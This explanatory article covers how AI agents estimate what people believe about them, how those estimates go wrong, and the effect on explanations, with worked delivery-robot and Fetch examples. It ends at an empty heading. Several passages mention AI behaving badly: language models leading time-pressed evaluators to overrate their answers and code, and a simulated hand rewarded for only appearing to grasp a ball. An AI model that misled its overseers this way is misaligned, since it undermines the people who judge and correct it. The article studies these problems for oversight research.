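# When an AI agent misjudges what a person believes about it: how the error grows, and how it can be found and corrected

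## Background: three models and two kinds of error

An AI agent that explains itself to a person, or adapts its behaviour to what the person expects, depends on an estimate of what that person believes about it. Researchers in human–robot interaction call this estimate a second-order mental model. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe it as a robot "forming a belief over a human's model of the robot". The idea comes from psychology, where theory of mind is the ability to infer other people's beliefs and motives from what they do, and second-order theory of mind extends this to beliefs about beliefs. In Brooks and Szafir's example, a robot arm packs boxes beside a walkway. Somebody who is confident that the arm will stay over its box walks close past it, while somebody who suspects that it may swing off to a new task keeps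 further away, though both are heading for the same place. A robot could not explain the difference without some idea of what each of them believes about the arm.

The estimate can be wrong, and it can be wrong about a person who understands the agent perfectly well. The agent may then clear up a confusion that does not exist, or go out of its way to meet an expectation nobody had. This is a separate problem from the more familiar one of people who misunderstand machines, such as the programmers in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) who overestimate an assistant and may waste time on tasks it cannot do. (To say that a robot "thinks" or "believes" something is shorthand throughout this field. The robot stores a value, or probabilities over several values, and plans with it.)

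### The three models

The notation comes from human-aware planning, a branch of AI planning in which the agent takes account of the people who watch it or work with it. A planning model, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define it, lists the facts that can hold in a task, the actions open to the agent, the starting state, the goal and the costs. Each action comes with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Three such models matter here:

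- M^R is the agent's own model: the goals, costs and abilities with which it actually plans.
- M^R_h is the person's model of the agent: what the person believes those goals, costs and abilities are.
- M̃^R_h, with a tilde for "approximation", is the agent's estimate of M^R_h, or the agent's guess for short.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the first two models differ in kind. The agent can carry out plans that fit M^R, but the person's model describes what they expect, and the agent may be unable to execute a plan that works in that model.

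The tilde tends to disappear. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, introduce it and then drop it in the same paragraph, on the ground that the approximation is all the robot has access to. That is true, and it makes the algorithms easier to write. But once a single symbol stands for both the person's belief and the robot's estimate of it, no equation can express the possibility that the two differ. (The same paper does later let the robot keep a set of candidate models, one of which is the person's real one.)

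Most of this work also assumes that the person's model has the same form as the agent's. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. Its robot represents itself and the user's view of it as two Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables joined by probabilities. Only the probabilities differ between the two networks, so the robot can identify which parts of it the user has understood. Real users' models can also have different variables. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites a study of an assistant built on a large language model, whose users commonly expected fixed rules or database lookups where the system chose its tools by probabilistic inference.

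### Ana and the delivery robot

The following hypothetical example covers only the simple case, in which a model has the right parameter but the wrong value for it. It adapts a delivery robot from *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), in which the robot teaches people its priorities by letting them watch its routes.

A robot carries parcels across a site laid out as a grid. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and crossing a mud patch adds a further 3. The robot chooses the route with the lower total penalty, so when a patch lies on the direct route, it goes round if the detour takes two extra steps but through the mud if the detour takes four. Ana, who works on the site, correctly believes that the robot's penalty for mud is 3, but the robot thinks she believes it is 5.

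Lee and colleagues also use a ratio of 3 to 1 between mud and steps, but their robot can recharge its battery on the way, and their four-step case contains two patches of mud. Their learner must learn how much weight the robot gives to mud. In our example, Ana already knows this, and the robot is the one that makes the mistake.

The three models then predict the following routes:

| Extra steps in the detour | Robot's own model (mud costs 3) | Ana's model of the robot (mud costs 3) | Robot's guess at Ana's model (mud costs 5) |
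|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |
| 4 | Goes through | Goes through | Goes round |
| 6 | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

The guess differs from the truth only in the middle row. (A detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so there are no cases of three or five.) The robot could work beside Ana for weeks, meeting short detours and very long ones, without either of them noticing a problem. When a four-step detour comes up, the robot will predict that the direct route surprises her, even though she expects it.

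### Why an agent needs the guess

An explanation is useful only if it tells the listener something they don't already know, so an agent that wants to explain a plan must estimate what the listener believes. Model reconciliation depends on this estimate because it explains a plan by telling the person the facts about the agent that make the plan look best in the person's model. Explicable behaviour depends on it too, because the agent chooses its behaviour to match what it thinks the person expects, even if it then does the task somewhat less well. In both cases the agent calculates with its estimate, M̃^R_h, because it has no access to the person's actual model of it, M^R_h.

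An agent also needs to guess what a person believes about it when it interprets feedback and instructions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose to treat such a reward as praise for the grasp the evaluators believed they saw. This requires a human belief model, a formal account of what an evaluator believes the agent did. They also cite work from 2024 in which language models led evaluators to overrate the models' answers and code when the evaluators were short of time or expertise.

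With instructions, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for tea and adds a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves. The robot cannot climb ladders, and the user does not know this. Taken literally the plan is useless. A robot that knows what its user believes, however, can run the plan inside the user's model, see that it ends with good leaves in the cup, and look for another way to get them. (The simulated ending also has a ladder standing by the cupboard, so the robot still has to ask which parts of it the user wanted.)

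Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a starker case in *Expectation Alignment*, in which a supervisor has confused two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. They prove that no reward function can both look right to this supervisor and send the robot to the safe state. The robot therefore has to represent the supervisor's mix-up, because searching harder for the supervisor's "true" reward function will not help.

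Modest experimental evidence suggests that a working guess is worth having. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) analysed data from 30 people who each taught a card-sorting rule to three versions of a software learner. One version tracked what the teacher thought it knew. Its two-part feedback led teachers to choose more informative cards than the other versions' feedback did, and teachers rated it more useful. Total teaching time did not differ significantly, and many participants could not tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach. The researchers acknowledge that the task was simple, and it is unclear how much the ability would matter in a harder one.

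### Whose error is it?

A misconception is the person's error, a difference between M^R_h and M^R, while a second-order error is the agent's, a difference between M̃^R_h and M^R_h. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes both in an earlier version of the card game. The teacher may misjudge what the robot knows about the rule, while the robot misjudges how the teacher sees its knowledge. A badly chosen remark from the robot can then prompt the teacher to repeat a part of the rule that the robot has already learned. A learner that keeps no model of the teacher has much the same problem, because it in effect assumes that the teacher sees its knowledge accurately.

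| | The agent is right about the person's belief | The agent is wrong about the person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is right about the agent** | A learner taught by the robot of Lee and colleagues predicts its route correctly in a test, and the robot records that she has understood. | Ana knows that mud costs the robot 3. The robot thinks she believes it costs 5. |
| **The person is wrong about the agent** | The tea drinker of Mechergui and Sreedharan thinks the robot can climb a ladder, and the robot knows this. | The teacher in the 2025 card game of Callaghan and colleagues thinks the robot has yet to learn where red cards go. The robot has learned it, and chooses its remarks as if the teacher knew. |

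For a single number, such as the cost of mud, the two errors add up. Let m be the true cost in the agent's own model, p the cost the person believes in, and g the agent's guess at p. Then

g − m = (p − m) + (g − p).

The first bracket is the misconception and the second is the second-order error. The agent knows g and m, so it can calculate the left-hand side. It cannot calculate either bracket, because p is in the person's head. For Ana the sum is 2 = 0 + 2. Suppose her colleague Ben does believe that mud costs 5, and the robot has guessed this correctly. For Ben the sum is 2 = 2 + 0. The robot calculates a gap of 2 in both cases and will treat Ana and Ben alike, although only Ben needs the correction. The errors can also cancel. If the robot thought Ben believed that mud costs 3, it would find no gap and would not correct his misconception.

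Chakraborti and colleagues treat a person's mistaken view of the robot as a known unknown, since the robot knows the truth about itself and can compare the two. They reserve the phrase "does not know what it does not know" for the robot's errors about the person's abilities and goals. This distinction seems less firm in Ana's case. If the robot spreads its probability over 3, 4 and 5, it has a known unknown and could act with care or ask. If it has stored a confident 5, it has no record of any doubt, and knowing its own costs exactly does not help it.

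### What "compounding" means

A second-order error can persist without growing. If the robot told Ana every morning that its penalty for mud is only 3, and she nodded and carried on as before, it would be making the same mistake each day. The error grows when the agent acts on a wrong guess and that action changes the evidence for its next guess. Suppose the robot takes the four-step detour because it thinks Ana expects one. Anything she says or does next may be influenced by having watched that detour. If the robot treats her reaction as independent evidence of what she believed all along, it is partly measuring the effect of its own mistake.

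The word has an older technical use in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that small errors carry a robot into situations that the expert's demonstrations hardly cover, where it makes more errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) traces the mathematics to a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell, in which the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. The intuition is that a learner gets lost at its first mistake and stays lost until the end. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and a task of 50 steps, such a learner loses about 11 steps on average. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be half a step.

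The arithmetic of imitation learning does not carry over to Ana's case, because what drifts here is partly a person's beliefs rather than only the robot's situation, and a person can object. Researchers on conversational AI use the term "mutual theory of mind". *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) describes this as each side holding a theory of the other's mind and revising it from the other's feedback. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) explicitly includes the AI system's picture of how the person sees it. The same exchange that lets a wrong guess contaminate later evidence could also let Ana correct the robot, simply by telling it that she knew about the mud. Whether the error grows or dies out depends on how much the robot's behaviour changes what she believes and does, and on whether the robot accounts for its own part in that change.

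## How the agent's guess goes wrong

In the running example, the robot thinks Ana puts the cost of mud at 5, when she correctly puts it at 3. A designer may have typed in the 5, or the robot may have worked it out from where Ana walks, from things she has said, or from a record of the routes she has watched. All four methods can produce the same wrong number, but how the error changes over time depends on the method. A typed-in default stays wrong until somebody changes it, while a robot that misreads Ana's movements can become more certain of its mistake every day.

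### A default user

The simplest guess is the one the designer makes before the agent has met anybody. Sreedharan and colleagues point to early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, which seemed to rely on drivers to become fully alert and take over whenever the system met an unforeseen situation. They call this expectation unrealistic and link it to catastrophic failures. It is a mistake about drivers' abilities, but it probably rests on a mistake about their beliefs. People watch the road less if they think the car can cope, so a design that depends on vigilant drivers also depends on drivers knowing the system's limits.

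Defaults that concern only beliefs are also easy to find. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. An engineer expects this, but a lay observer may find it pointless. If the designer assumes by default that the user is an engineer, Fetch will leave lay observers puzzled, while the opposite default will make it explain the crouch to engineers who already know the reason.

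A default can be the best available guess and still be wrong about the same people every time. Suppose a survey found that seven in ten workers on Ana's site believe the robot's penalty for crossing mud is 5. A designer who has to store one number should store 5, and the robot will then be wrong about Ana for as long as she works there. Storing the survey results as probabilities is safer because the robot can revise them. Brooks and Szafir instead start with equal probabilities for each belief on a list of four. But the list is also a default, and the robot will still assign one of the four to someone whose real belief is missing from it.

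### Reading beliefs from actions

Brooks and Szafir's method works backwards from what a person does. It treats the person as a planner who has a goal, knows the layout and holds some belief b about how the robot will move. For each candidate belief, the method calculates Q(s, b, a), the long-run value to the person of taking action a in situation s if the robot behaves as b predicts. It then assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the better action:

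P(a | s, b) = exp(Q(s, b, a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get from actions back to beliefs, the robot multiplies these probabilities over everything it has seen the person do and applies Bayes' rule:

P(b | actions) ∝ P(b) × P(a₁ | s₁, b) × P(a₂ | s₂, b) × …

To test this, Brooks and Szafir asked 102 people online to steer a circle across a grid without hitting a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed square or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, participants read which rule the robot would follow, practised, and had to predict its next move correctly, so the researchers knew what they believed. The researchers used ten people's data to estimate how much participants cared about reaching the goal and saving moves, then tried the method on the other 92. Its first guess at a participant's belief was right in 45.2 per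 cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The participant's actual belief was among its first two guesses in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

That is real information from a very brief encounter, but it also means that the method's first choice was wrong more than half the time about people who understood the robot perfectly well. In most of these mistakes, the method confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed square, or the random robot with the chasing one. So it could often identify whether a person thought the robot was safe to pass closely, but had trouble identifying why. This may be good enough for a robot that only has to decide how much room to leave. It is much less useful for choosing an explanation, because a person who thinks the robot moves at random needs a different explanation from someone who thinks it is chasing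 them.

The method makes two strong assumptions: that the person's belief stays fixed during the encounter, and that the robot already knows what the person wants. The second one causes the main confound. The reward function in the experiment had a value for reaching the goal, a charge for each move and a discount on later rewards, and nothing for how comfortable people feel near a robot. Yet Brooks and Szafir themselves cite research in which people kept different distances from the same robot depending on how likeable it was. Somebody who walks in a wide arc around a robot arm may expect it to swing out. They may also just dislike it, or always walk that way. (Or they may be exaggerating on purpose, to teach the robot to keep its distance.)

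On days when the detour takes four steps, Ana can cross the site by the lane on the robot's detour, or walk round the lane and lose 1 in extra effort. If she believed the robot's penalty for mud was 5, she would expect to meet it in the lane and lose 3 waiting for it to pass. Since she believes the penalty is 3, she expects the robot to go through the mud and leave the lane empty. But the lane is noisy, and she dislikes it enough that using it also loses her 3, so she usually walks round.

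The robot does not account for the noise. It calculates that someone who believes 3 is choosing between 0 for the lane and −1 for walking round, and will walk round with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.27. Someone who believes 5 is choosing between −3 for the lane and −1 for walking round, and will walk round with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹) = 0.88. The robot starts from even odds. After it sees Ana walk round once, it calculates the probability that she believes 5 as 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77 per cent.

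| What the robot assumes about Ana | Chance she walks round if she believes 3 | Chance she walks round if she believes 5 | Robot's probability for 5 after one walk round | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind the lane | 0.27 | 0.88 | 77% | 97% |
| She dislikes the lane (true) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 53% | 59% |
| She always walks round, out of habit | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The robot is wrong only about what Ana likes, but that mistake makes it nearly certain of something false about what she believes. Watching her for longer makes the error worse. She uses the lane on about one walk in eight, and each of those walks is evidence against 5, but not enough to offset the walks where she goes round. Her choices on these days can never reveal the error, because a person who dislikes the lane and believes 3 walks round with the same probability, 0.88, as a person who doesn't mind it and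 believes 5.

An obvious improvement is to infer beliefs and preferences together. Brooks and Szafir derived a version for beliefs and goals, and it guessed people's goals about as well as a simpler method that treated the robot as a fixed obstacle. The goals were three squares on the grid, so the experiment doesn't show whether joint inference could separate dislike from fear. Joint inference would help somewhat with Ana. A robot that began with equal weight on both beliefs and both preferences would put 5 at 70 per cent after three walks round, instead of 97. It would still lean the wrong way, but it would be uncertain enough to justify asking her.

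### Reading beliefs from conversation

An assistant mostly has to infer what people expect from their remarks about other things. This introduces confounds similar to those with footsteps, although words should be better evidence because people can say what they expect.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* provides some evidence from 23,400 simulated conversations, in which language models played both user and assistant. The researchers gave the simulated users different characteristics and measured the share of their messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking "What do you think?". Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised this share by 13.4 percentage points, and describing the user as extraverted raised it by 12.1. Characteristics related to AI itself had the smallest effects. The share rose both for users described as having little experience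 of AI and for those described as having a great deal, and the two increases differed by only about a percentage point.

An assistant that took such messages as a sign of what the user believes about it would therefore be responding in good part to loneliness and talkativeness. The paper also cites older research that distinguishes applying social rules to computers without thinking from deliberately believing that a machine has human characteristics. A user who asks "What do you think?" could be doing either. When the researchers left out messages that asked for the assistant's view, the two largest effects fell by about half. These results come from simulated users and changed with the model that played the user, so they are only hypotheses about real people.

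In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had real people cook burgers in a video game alongside an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Each person played with two versions of the agent. One had an extra module that inferred the person's state of mind from their actions and messages, and adjusted the agent's behaviour to suit. The researchers also varied who could send messages. They had usable data from 68 people.

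The module made no significant difference to team scores, though it made people feel slightly better understood (an effect of 0.336 standard deviations). In an earlier test with a simple rule-based partner, however, the module raised the agent's average team score from 115.5 over ten games without it to 136 over ten games with it. Perhaps the module was better at modelling a partner that never changed than people who did, but the study did not test this, and the two set-ups differed in other ways.

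People also told the agent very little. Those who could send messages did so by clicking buttons, but most sent fewer than one per game on average. They reported that sending messages added to their workload and hurt their play, and teams that could not exchange messages scored highest. When asked how they could tell whether the agent understood them, participants tended to mention how well it coordinated with them. Coordination is sensible to look at, but an agent with a wrong guess about a person can still coordinate smoothly until the guess affects what it should do. The delivery robot does this with Ana on every day without a four-step detour.

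The position paper *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that researchers should stop collecting theory-of-mind scores and study how a system changes people's behaviour when they work together. The burger study supports this to some extent, since a module that looked useful in isolation did little to help the team. But team outcomes can hide a wrong guess as easily as test scores can. To find a second-order error, somebody has to ask the agent what it thinks the person believes and ask the person what they actually believe.

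### Predicting what the person has learned

An agent can also keep track of what the person must have learned by now. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes AI systems that build a model of the user and help the user build an accurate model of the system, in the way a teacher explains something to a learner. This depends on something like that tracking, because a teacher has to know what the learner already understands.

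Brooks and Szafir call the basic technique open-loop. The agent starts with an assumption about what the person believes, works out how each thing the person sees should change that belief, and never checks the result against what the person does. This requires the agent to know three things it usually doesn't: what the person believed at the start, what they noticed, and how they learn from it.

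Ana's colleague Ben really does believe that mud costs 5, and the robot starts with the right guess about him. Ben then watches it go through the mud on a series of days when the detour would have taken four steps. A perfectly logical observer who knew how the robot chooses its routes would rule out 5 on the first day. The robot assumes, more cautiously, that each route closes half of the remaining gap between Ben's belief and the truth, but each route actually closes only a tenth of it. After t routes, the robot's guess is 3 + 2 × (1/2)ᵗ and Ben's belief is 3 + 2 × (9/10)ᵗ.

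| Routes Ben has watched | Robot's guess at Ben's belief | Ben's actual belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.62 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 4.31 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 3.96 |

Ben will expect the robot to take a four-step detour as long as he thinks the penalty for mud is more than 4. The robot's guess of his belief drops below 4 after two routes, but his actual belief takes seven. In between, the robot thinks Ben has understood and has no reason to explain anything, while he is still being surprised. The guess was accurate when the robot made it but is now out of date.

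The same method happens to work for Ana. If the robot wrongly starts her at 5 as well, its guess falls to 3.5 after two routes, and it correctly predicts that the muddy route will not surprise her. But it makes this prediction because it assumes she has learned something she already knew.

In Ben's case the problem eventually goes away, because he learns the truth. But people sometimes learn nothing from what they see, or learn the wrong thing. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this with beliefs about language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a predictor to find pairs that did produce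 a change. They ended up with 18,972 responses from 79 kinds of task. If a chatbot makes a mistake about tax law and assumes the user is now wary of it in general, that guess may be wrong as soon as the conversation moves on to medicine.

People can also generalise too far. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed at the first two might reasonably conclude that it can do all of mathematics. Accurate evidence has then moved the user further from the truth. A forward prediction like the robot's cannot represent this, because it assumes that learning always brings people's beliefs closer to the truth. In their data, where mistakes would have serious consequences, short interactions led people to overconfident conclusions about the largest models of the time, including GPT-4. BERT, a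 small language model from 2018, was better than larger and newer models at predicting these changes in belief. Models and people's experience of them have changed since 2024, so the particular errors may well be different now.

A guess can also become outdated when the agent changes and the person doesn't know. If engineers fit the delivery robot with better wheels, so that its penalty for mud is now 1, Ana's correct belief about the penalty becomes false. If the robot has stored the note "Ana knows my penalty for mud", that note becomes false at the same moment, and the robot has a second-order error. Much the same can happen when an assistant is updated without its users knowing.

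### How well language models track nested beliefs

The delivery robot stores its guess as a number that an engineer could look up. An assistant built on a language model usually has no such number, so its guess about what the user believes about it has to come from a general ability to track who thinks what. Researchers mostly test that ability with stories. Hi-ToM, a benchmark from 2023, has questions with up to four layers of belief, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. FANToM, from the same year, uses conversations and has at most two layers.

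You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, found that many questions of this sort are easier than they look. If all four characters watched somebody move the cake, and each knows that the others were watching, that one event settles every layer and the reader can ignore the nesting. The researchers counted how many different events in the story each question depended on. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 four-layer questions needed four. They did not audit FANToM, but they did audit two benchmarks that stop at two layers. Only 36.2 per cent of the two-layer questions in ToMi, and 6.6 per cent of those they checked in ExploreToM, needed two separate events. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can track each layer separately.

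Their replacement, HopToM, consists of 100 invented episodes, each written once as a story and once as a dialogue, with questions that need a separate event for every layer. These are the scores of four current models when asked for an answer directly:

| Model | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
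| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

The first two columns matter most for an agent's guess about a person. Ana's belief about how bad mud is for the robot is one layer, from the robot's point of view. A teacher's belief about what a software learner knows, as in the card game of Callaghan and colleagues, is two. Scores drop sharply between those columns for three of the four models, although they probably understate what the models can do with more time. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning on the story versions, the average for two layers was 62 per cent, and with extended thinking the models averaged 60.5 per cent even at four layers. People also found the questions hard, answering a third of them correctly in a small pilot in which they could not reread the stories.

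You et al. examined two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and found that most of their wrong answers to two-layer questions gave the innermost character's own belief. Asked what Amy thinks Ben believes, the models answered with what Ben believes. An assistant that made this mistake about itself would answer the question "what does the user think I know?" with what it does know. It would then assume that every user has an accurate picture of it, and would never find a misconception to correct. Whether assistants do this is an open question, because HopToM's questions are only about characters in stories. They also leave out uncertainty, degrees of trust, and beliefs that a reader has to infer from indirect cues, which are most of the evidence an assistant has.

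In 2024, Verma and colleagues came closer to this problem by proposing that a robot could use a language model to predict how a human observer would see its behaviour. They tested GPT-4 in this role on 20 written situations. In one, the question was whether an observer could tell where a robot called Fetch was heading after it had picked up a block and taken a step to the left. GPT-4's answers closely matched those of ordinary participants. The researchers then added to every situation that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got 1 of the 20 right. In a follow-up, 20 people watched a blurred video of Fetch, and 15 of them correctly chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images answered wrongly, even though it wrote that it couldn't see the robot.

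These questions test the right sort of guess because they are about beliefs on a robot's behaviour, but the robot is a third party, and GPT-4 was not asked about itself. The model dates from 2023, so its result of 1 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate for current systems. HopToM suggests that 2026 models still have difficulty keeping track of who saw what, at least when they answer without reasoning first.

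A direct test would compare an assistant's guess about its user with what that user believes about the assistant. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) provide most of what this test would need in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They took answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and recorded the probability each model gave to its own answer being right. They then showed the answers and the models' explanations to a total of 301 participants across all their experiments, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

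The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants' judgments did. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. For participants reading the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59 or 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, the gap between participants and models narrowed.

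The model's confidence belongs to M^R and the participant's to M^R_h, so the assistant would have to estimate the participant's. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate their method with a made-up case in which the model gives its answer a 0.46 probability of being correct and the reader gives it 0.95. If the assistant assumed that its explanation had conveyed its doubts, it would guess that the reader also thought 0.46. The reader's error would be +0.49 and the assistant's would be −0.49. The two errors would cancel, and the assistant would see no reason to add a warning, even though the answer in this example is wrong.

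## Explanations that answer a misconception the person does not have

An agent that wrongly thinks it has conveyed its doubts will leave out a warning that the reader needs. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and explain something to a person who was never confused about it. Model reconciliation can produce both mistakes because it starts from the agent's guess about what the person believes.

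### How the search works

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a search problem. They break each planning model down into single statements, for instance that an action needs a certain condition. The difference between two models is then a list of statements that appear in only one of them. An explanation E is a selection of changes from that list. It is complete if the agent's plan π is at least as cheap as any other plan in the updated model, M̂ = M̃^R_h + E:

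C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂).

Here C(π, M̂) is the cost of the agent's plan in the updated model and C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. A plan that would fail counts as infinitely expensive. To find the shortest complete explanation, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Start with the agent's guess at the person's model, unchanged.
2. Take the model with the fewest changes so far and work out the cheapest plan in it.
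3. If the agent's own plan costs no more than that, stop and tell the person the changes.
4. Otherwise, produce every model that is one change closer to the agent's own, add these to the queue and go back to step 2.

If several models have the same number of changes, the algorithm prefers changes to actions that appear in the agent's plan or in the plan the person would expect, and picks at random among those. The search can be slow, because step 2 means solving a whole planning problem each time and twenty differences can be combined in more than a million ways. Every change has to bring the model closer to the agent's own, so the agent tells the person only things that it holds to be true. (Without that rule, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, the same search could produce lies.)

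They acknowledge that the guess is only an approximation, but the algorithm has no step that checks it against the person.

Their running example is the robot Fetch, which here has to carry a block to another location. It plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. Three facts explain the tuck:

- The arm rule: Fetch must tuck its arm before it drives.
- The torso rule: Fetch must lower its torso before it drives.
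- The link: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Fetch can also lower its torso with a separate crouching action. If every action costs the same, an observer's view of the plan depends on which of these facts they know:

| Facts the observer knows | What the observer expects between pick-up and put-down | How Fetch's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drive | Works, but has a needless step |
| Arm rule | Tuck, drive | Best |
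| Torso rule | Crouch, drive | Fails |
| Link | Drive | Works, but has a needless step |
| Arm rule and torso rule | Tuck, crouch, drive | Fails |
| Arm rule and link | Tuck, drive | Best |
| Torso rule and link | Tuck or crouch, then drive | Equal best |
| All three | Tuck, drive | Best |

For an observer who knows none of the facts, the shortest complete explanation is the arm rule alone. Two differences between the models remain, but the observer can no longer think of a better plan.

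### Running the search on a wrong guess

Suppose the observer is an engineer who knows all three facts, but Fetch guesses that she knows none. It tells her that it must tuck its arm before it drives. She already knew that, so the explanation wastes a few seconds of her time and may annoy her.

Suppose the observer knows nothing about the robot, but Fetch assumes he is an engineer. The algorithm finds that the plan is already the best one in the guessed model, so it stops and Fetch gives no explanation. If Fetch instead assumes that he knows both rules and lacks only the link, it tells him that tucking the arm lowers the torso, but he still doesn't know why the torso should be lowered.

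A wrong guess can also turn a satisfied observer into a dissatisfied one. Suppose an observer knows only the arm rule, which is enough to make the plan look right to her, but Fetch guesses that she knows only the link. In that guessed model, either rule would complete the explanation, so the algorithm picks one at random. If it picks the torso rule, she knows both rules but not the link. Although everything Fetch has told her is true, she now thinks that Fetch will drive with its torso raised and that the plan she had accepted will fail.

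In this example, an observer might know any of eight sets of facts, so Fetch can guess wrongly in 56 ways. In 28 of them, the observer already thinks the plan is the best one. Fetch gives her an explanation she doesn't need in 16 of those 28 cases, but it can make the plan look wrong only in the case just described. In the other 28, she does need an explanation, and in 24 of those the plan still looks wrong or wasteful after Fetch has finished. These counts are not probabilities, since some mistakes are much more likely than others, and a different task would give different numbers. In this task, at least, wrong guesses do harm mostly because Fetch leaves out what the observer needs to know, and unneeded explanations are usually harmless.

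### When a true fact undoes an explanation

Even if the guess was right, a complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. Sreedharan and colleagues show this with an observer who knew none of the facts and accepts the plan after hearing the arm rule. If he later learns that Fetch must lower its torso before driving, he will think the plan would fail, because he still doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

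They call an explanation monotonic if the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the person later discovers. To find the shortest monotonic explanation, their algorithm searches in the other direction, starting from the agent's own model and looking for the largest set of facts that the agent can safely leave unsaid. A set is safe if the plan remains optimal in the model that lacks all of those facts and in every model between that one and the agent's own. The agent then tells the person everything else.

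For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation consists of the torso rule and the link. Once the observer knows both, the plan is at least tied for best, whether or not he ever learns the arm rule. This explanation is one fact longer than the shortest complete explanation, which consists of a single fact that the monotonic one leaves out. So an agent that starts with the shorter explanation can't always extend it later without some wasted effort. Sreedharan and colleagues compare the shorter kind to teaching Newton's physics at school and leaving relativity for university. They compare monotonic explanations to what doctors tell patients, which is less than they tell other doctors but still has to avoid contradictions as treatment goes on.

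The guarantee holds only if the guess is right, however. If Fetch thinks that the observer already knows the link, it will count the arm rule alone as monotonic, because none of the facts missing from the guessed model could spoil it. An observer who doesn't know the link will accept the explanation and then lose confidence in the plan when he finds out about the torso rule, just as before. Listing every difference between the models is no cure either, since the agent can list only the differences between its own model and its guess. (A conformant explanation, which has to work for every belief the agent thinks the person might hold, is safer, but it can still fail for somebody whose belief the agent has not considered.)

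The order of facts in an explanation also matters. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who suggests a trip to an outlet store. Her friend Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that it is a holiday and the shops are closed. Amy is annoyed because she has been planning the trip while Monica talked. The researchers argue that people revise their plans during an explanation. They learned which orders people preferred from explanations that people provided, and report that using such an order improved performance and reduced mental effort compared with two other methods.

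The order of Fetch's monotonic explanation matters when its guess about the listener is unreliable. If Fetch begins with the torso rule, a listener who knows nothing, or who knows only the arm rule, will briefly think that the plan cannot work. No listener will think so at any point if Fetch begins with the link. An agent that is unsure what its listener knows could reduce the risk by choosing the order well, though only if the listener stays until the end.

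### When people ask for an explanation

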